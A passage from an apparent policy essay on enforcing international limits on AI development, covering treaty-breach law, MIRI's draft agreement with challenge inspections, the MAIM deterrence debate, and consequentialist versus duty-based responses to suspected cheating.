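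Consultation and publicity have worked against a great power at least once. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The United States could wait six years because the radar never came into operation, but a secret AI project would probably not leave that much time.

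A state's refusal of a challenge inspection is some evidence that it is guilty. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one, protecting military secrets, 40%. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 44% to about 64%. These refusal rates are invented, and Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors shows how badly a government can misjudge them.

Publicizing a violation works only if other countries believe the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to make the case led many allies to distrust American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator. Evidence of an AI violation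 could be harder to share than a picture of a radar, because the record of a secret training run might identify the person who leaked it.

Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to a nuclear deal in the 1990s, but the country tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions also need a coalition, but Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's. A dangerous AI system could threaten every country, which might make a coalition easier to form if governments accepted the danger.

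The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to withhold if it wants to punish a suspected violation with a chip embargo. An embargo would also leave the suspect with the chips it already has, which might be enough to finish the forbidden project. China can also retaliate, as it did in April 2025 when it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

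### When a breach releases the other parties

Treaty law allows parties to stop observing their own limits in response to a serious violation. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one party entitles the other to end or suspend the treaty in whole or in part.

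If the treaty has more than two parties, those other than the violator can end or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers commonly give disarmament as an example, since a country cannot disarm towards some states and stay armed towards others. A cap on AI training would probably qualify for the same reason.

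A state can end a treaty in response to a breach only after the breach has happened. In 1992 Hungary ended a treaty on dams on the Danube because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because only the diversion broke the treaty. Under an AI treaty that banned only large training runs, a state that saw its rival equipping a hidden data centre could likewise have to wait until a banned run began. Banning undeclared data centres as well, as MIRI's draft does, would avoid this problem.

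Except in cases of special urgency, a state that invokes a breach must also give at least three months' notice, by the end of which a hundred-day training run would be nearly over.

A state can take far longer to leave a violated treaty than the law requires. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not declare a material breach until December 2018. It left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile. Leaving freed the United States to build similar weapons, the kind of restoration that Iklé considered a weak deterrent.

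Article 60 lets parties write their own rules for a breach. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would require specified work to slow or pause, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI. Negotiators could also agree in advance on what evidence of cheating would suspend a limit, and for how long.

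### Enforcement in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues designed the procedure in their draft to be fast enough that parties will wait for its result. A government must acknowledge a question about its conduct within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If doubts remain, the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, can order a challenge inspection.

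The host country would have to open the site to inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove many chips, but not to delete files. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, and both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors.

The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This makes the procedure weakest against the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the coalition collects, which they can combine with their own intelligence.

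If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as military force. A state may also take Protective Actions itself if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The state must publicly explain its purpose and stop when the threat is gone, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

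A nuclear power under attack seems unlikely to keep that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The legal basis for an attack is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat may justify acting first.

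Leaving the agreement would be difficult too. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These rules make sense if superintelligence anywhere endangers everyone, but they also make open withdrawal much less attractive, so a government that wanted to leave might cheat instead.

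### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that can begin without a treaty. They argue that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. Each state, expecting this, would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

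MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims and gives his own odds for each, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60%).
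3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

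Fully automated research is also the main red line that MAIM's supporters propose. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI will take over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, then cross it too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can deter, and point out that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response. But a company can automate its research in private, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid.

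That makes observation the central difficulty, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute the danger to the race. They may be right, but a state relying on MAIM would still have to choose its targets. If it attacked after every alarm like the one in the earlier monitoring example, it would hit an innocent project 56% of the time. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

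Another objection is that the threat may not be strong enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. In the simulation exercises its analyst had seen, the United States and China slowed but did not halt each other. A stronger threat would have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose safer methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings.

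*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of open attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a project that a rival government can easily disrupt may also be easier for criminals to steal from.

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence against a bid for total power. On a duty-based view, self-defence justifies the threats only if the target is making such a bid or endangering others, which again requires evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of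 the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to enforce limits than as a substitute for verifying them.

Other strategists want to make a rival's lead less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to withstand a rival's breakout has less reason to attack on weak evidence.

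### An alarm that leaves the odds near even

Suppose an alarm has raised the estimated chance of cheating to 44%. A consequentialist and a duty theorist would both begin with consultation and a second check, which require few resources and do little harm to an innocent party. They may disagree about sanctions if the suspect refuses further checks.

Suppose sanctions would prevent 30 units of harm if the suspected state is guilty and cause 10 if it is innocent. Even if the probability of guilt is only 44%, the expected benefit is 13.2 units and the expected harm is 5.6. A consequentialist could therefore favour punishing a state that is more likely innocent than guilty, unless the damage to trust in the agreement outweighed the net benefit.

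A duty theorist would object that the suspect has probably done nothing to deserve punishment. International law also gives states a reason to be cautious. A state may respond to another's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, but if the accusation turns out to be false, the state that took them has broken the law.

Agreeing on the response in advance would narrow this disagreement. A treaty could require a state that refuses an inspection to switch off the chips at the site until inspectors have visited, with compensation if they find nothing. An innocent state would still temporarily lose the use of its chips, but it would have agreed to that beforehand, and nobody would have declared it guilty.

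### A small breach that harmed nobody

Suppose inspectors discover that a company exceeded a training cap by 5% two years ago, with government approval, and that the resulting model was useless. A consequentialist would care mainly about whether the breach was a test of the other parties' resolve. A duty theorist would want the government to admit the breach and explain how it will prevent another. Both would accept a mild response, such as extra inspections of that company, and would want to keep the agreement.

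Article 60 provides limited protection against an excessive response. It refers to the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the violation, so read literally, even exceeding a limit by 5% might count as a material breach. A government that already wanted to leave the treaty could use this as a pretext. Negotiators could prevent that by defining a minor breach and setting a fixed penalty for it.

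The two justifications may still conflict over disclosure. If opponents would use news of a breach to destroy the treaty, a consequentialist might keep the breach secret, even from some of the parties. On the duty-based view, all the parties are entitled to know because the violator made its promise to all of them. A confidential report to every party would respect that right without giving opponents a public scandal.

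### A secret project close to success

In the hardest case, several independent sources indicate that a state is secretly building a superintelligence and may finish within months. Both justifications support urgent action, including demands for immediate access, public exposure and severe sanctions. Neither requires the other parties to act as if the agreement were still working, and those parties may have to decide quickly whether to use force or restart their own work.

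In the earlier illustrative figures, secret cheating causes 35 points of harm, including the risk of domination, and full compliance causes 2. Suppose a strike would stop the project 60% of the time. With no risk of war, the strike would reduce the expected harm to 15.2 points. But if nuclear war counts as 100 points, a strike with more than about a 20% chance of causing it would be worse than doing nothing.

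An open race had an expected harm of 15 points, about the same as a strike with no risk of war. A consequentialist would therefore prefer to restart development if there were still time to catch up. If the rival were about to finish, restarting would add another dangerous project without preventing the rival's success, so discovering the violation late increases the temptation to use force.

A duty theorist would say that the violator can no longer complain if the other parties stop keeping their promise to it. But people in other countries have broken no promise and never consented to the risk from a second project. Restarting development would wrong them unless it protected them in a way that nothing safer could. Force aimed narrowly at the violator's project is easier to defend as protection of the people that project threatens, but a strike that could start a nuclear war would endanger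 those same people.

This creates a problem for deterrence, because Gan's model relies on the threat to resume racing, and a government that considers racing wrong cannot honestly make that threat. In 1978, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar paradox of nuclear deterrence, in which it may be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. A consequentialist government may have the same problem if racing would no longer help once the rival had cheated. Either government would do better to rely on penalties it would be willing to impose, such as sanctions or the loss of chips, and to have them ready before anyone cheats.
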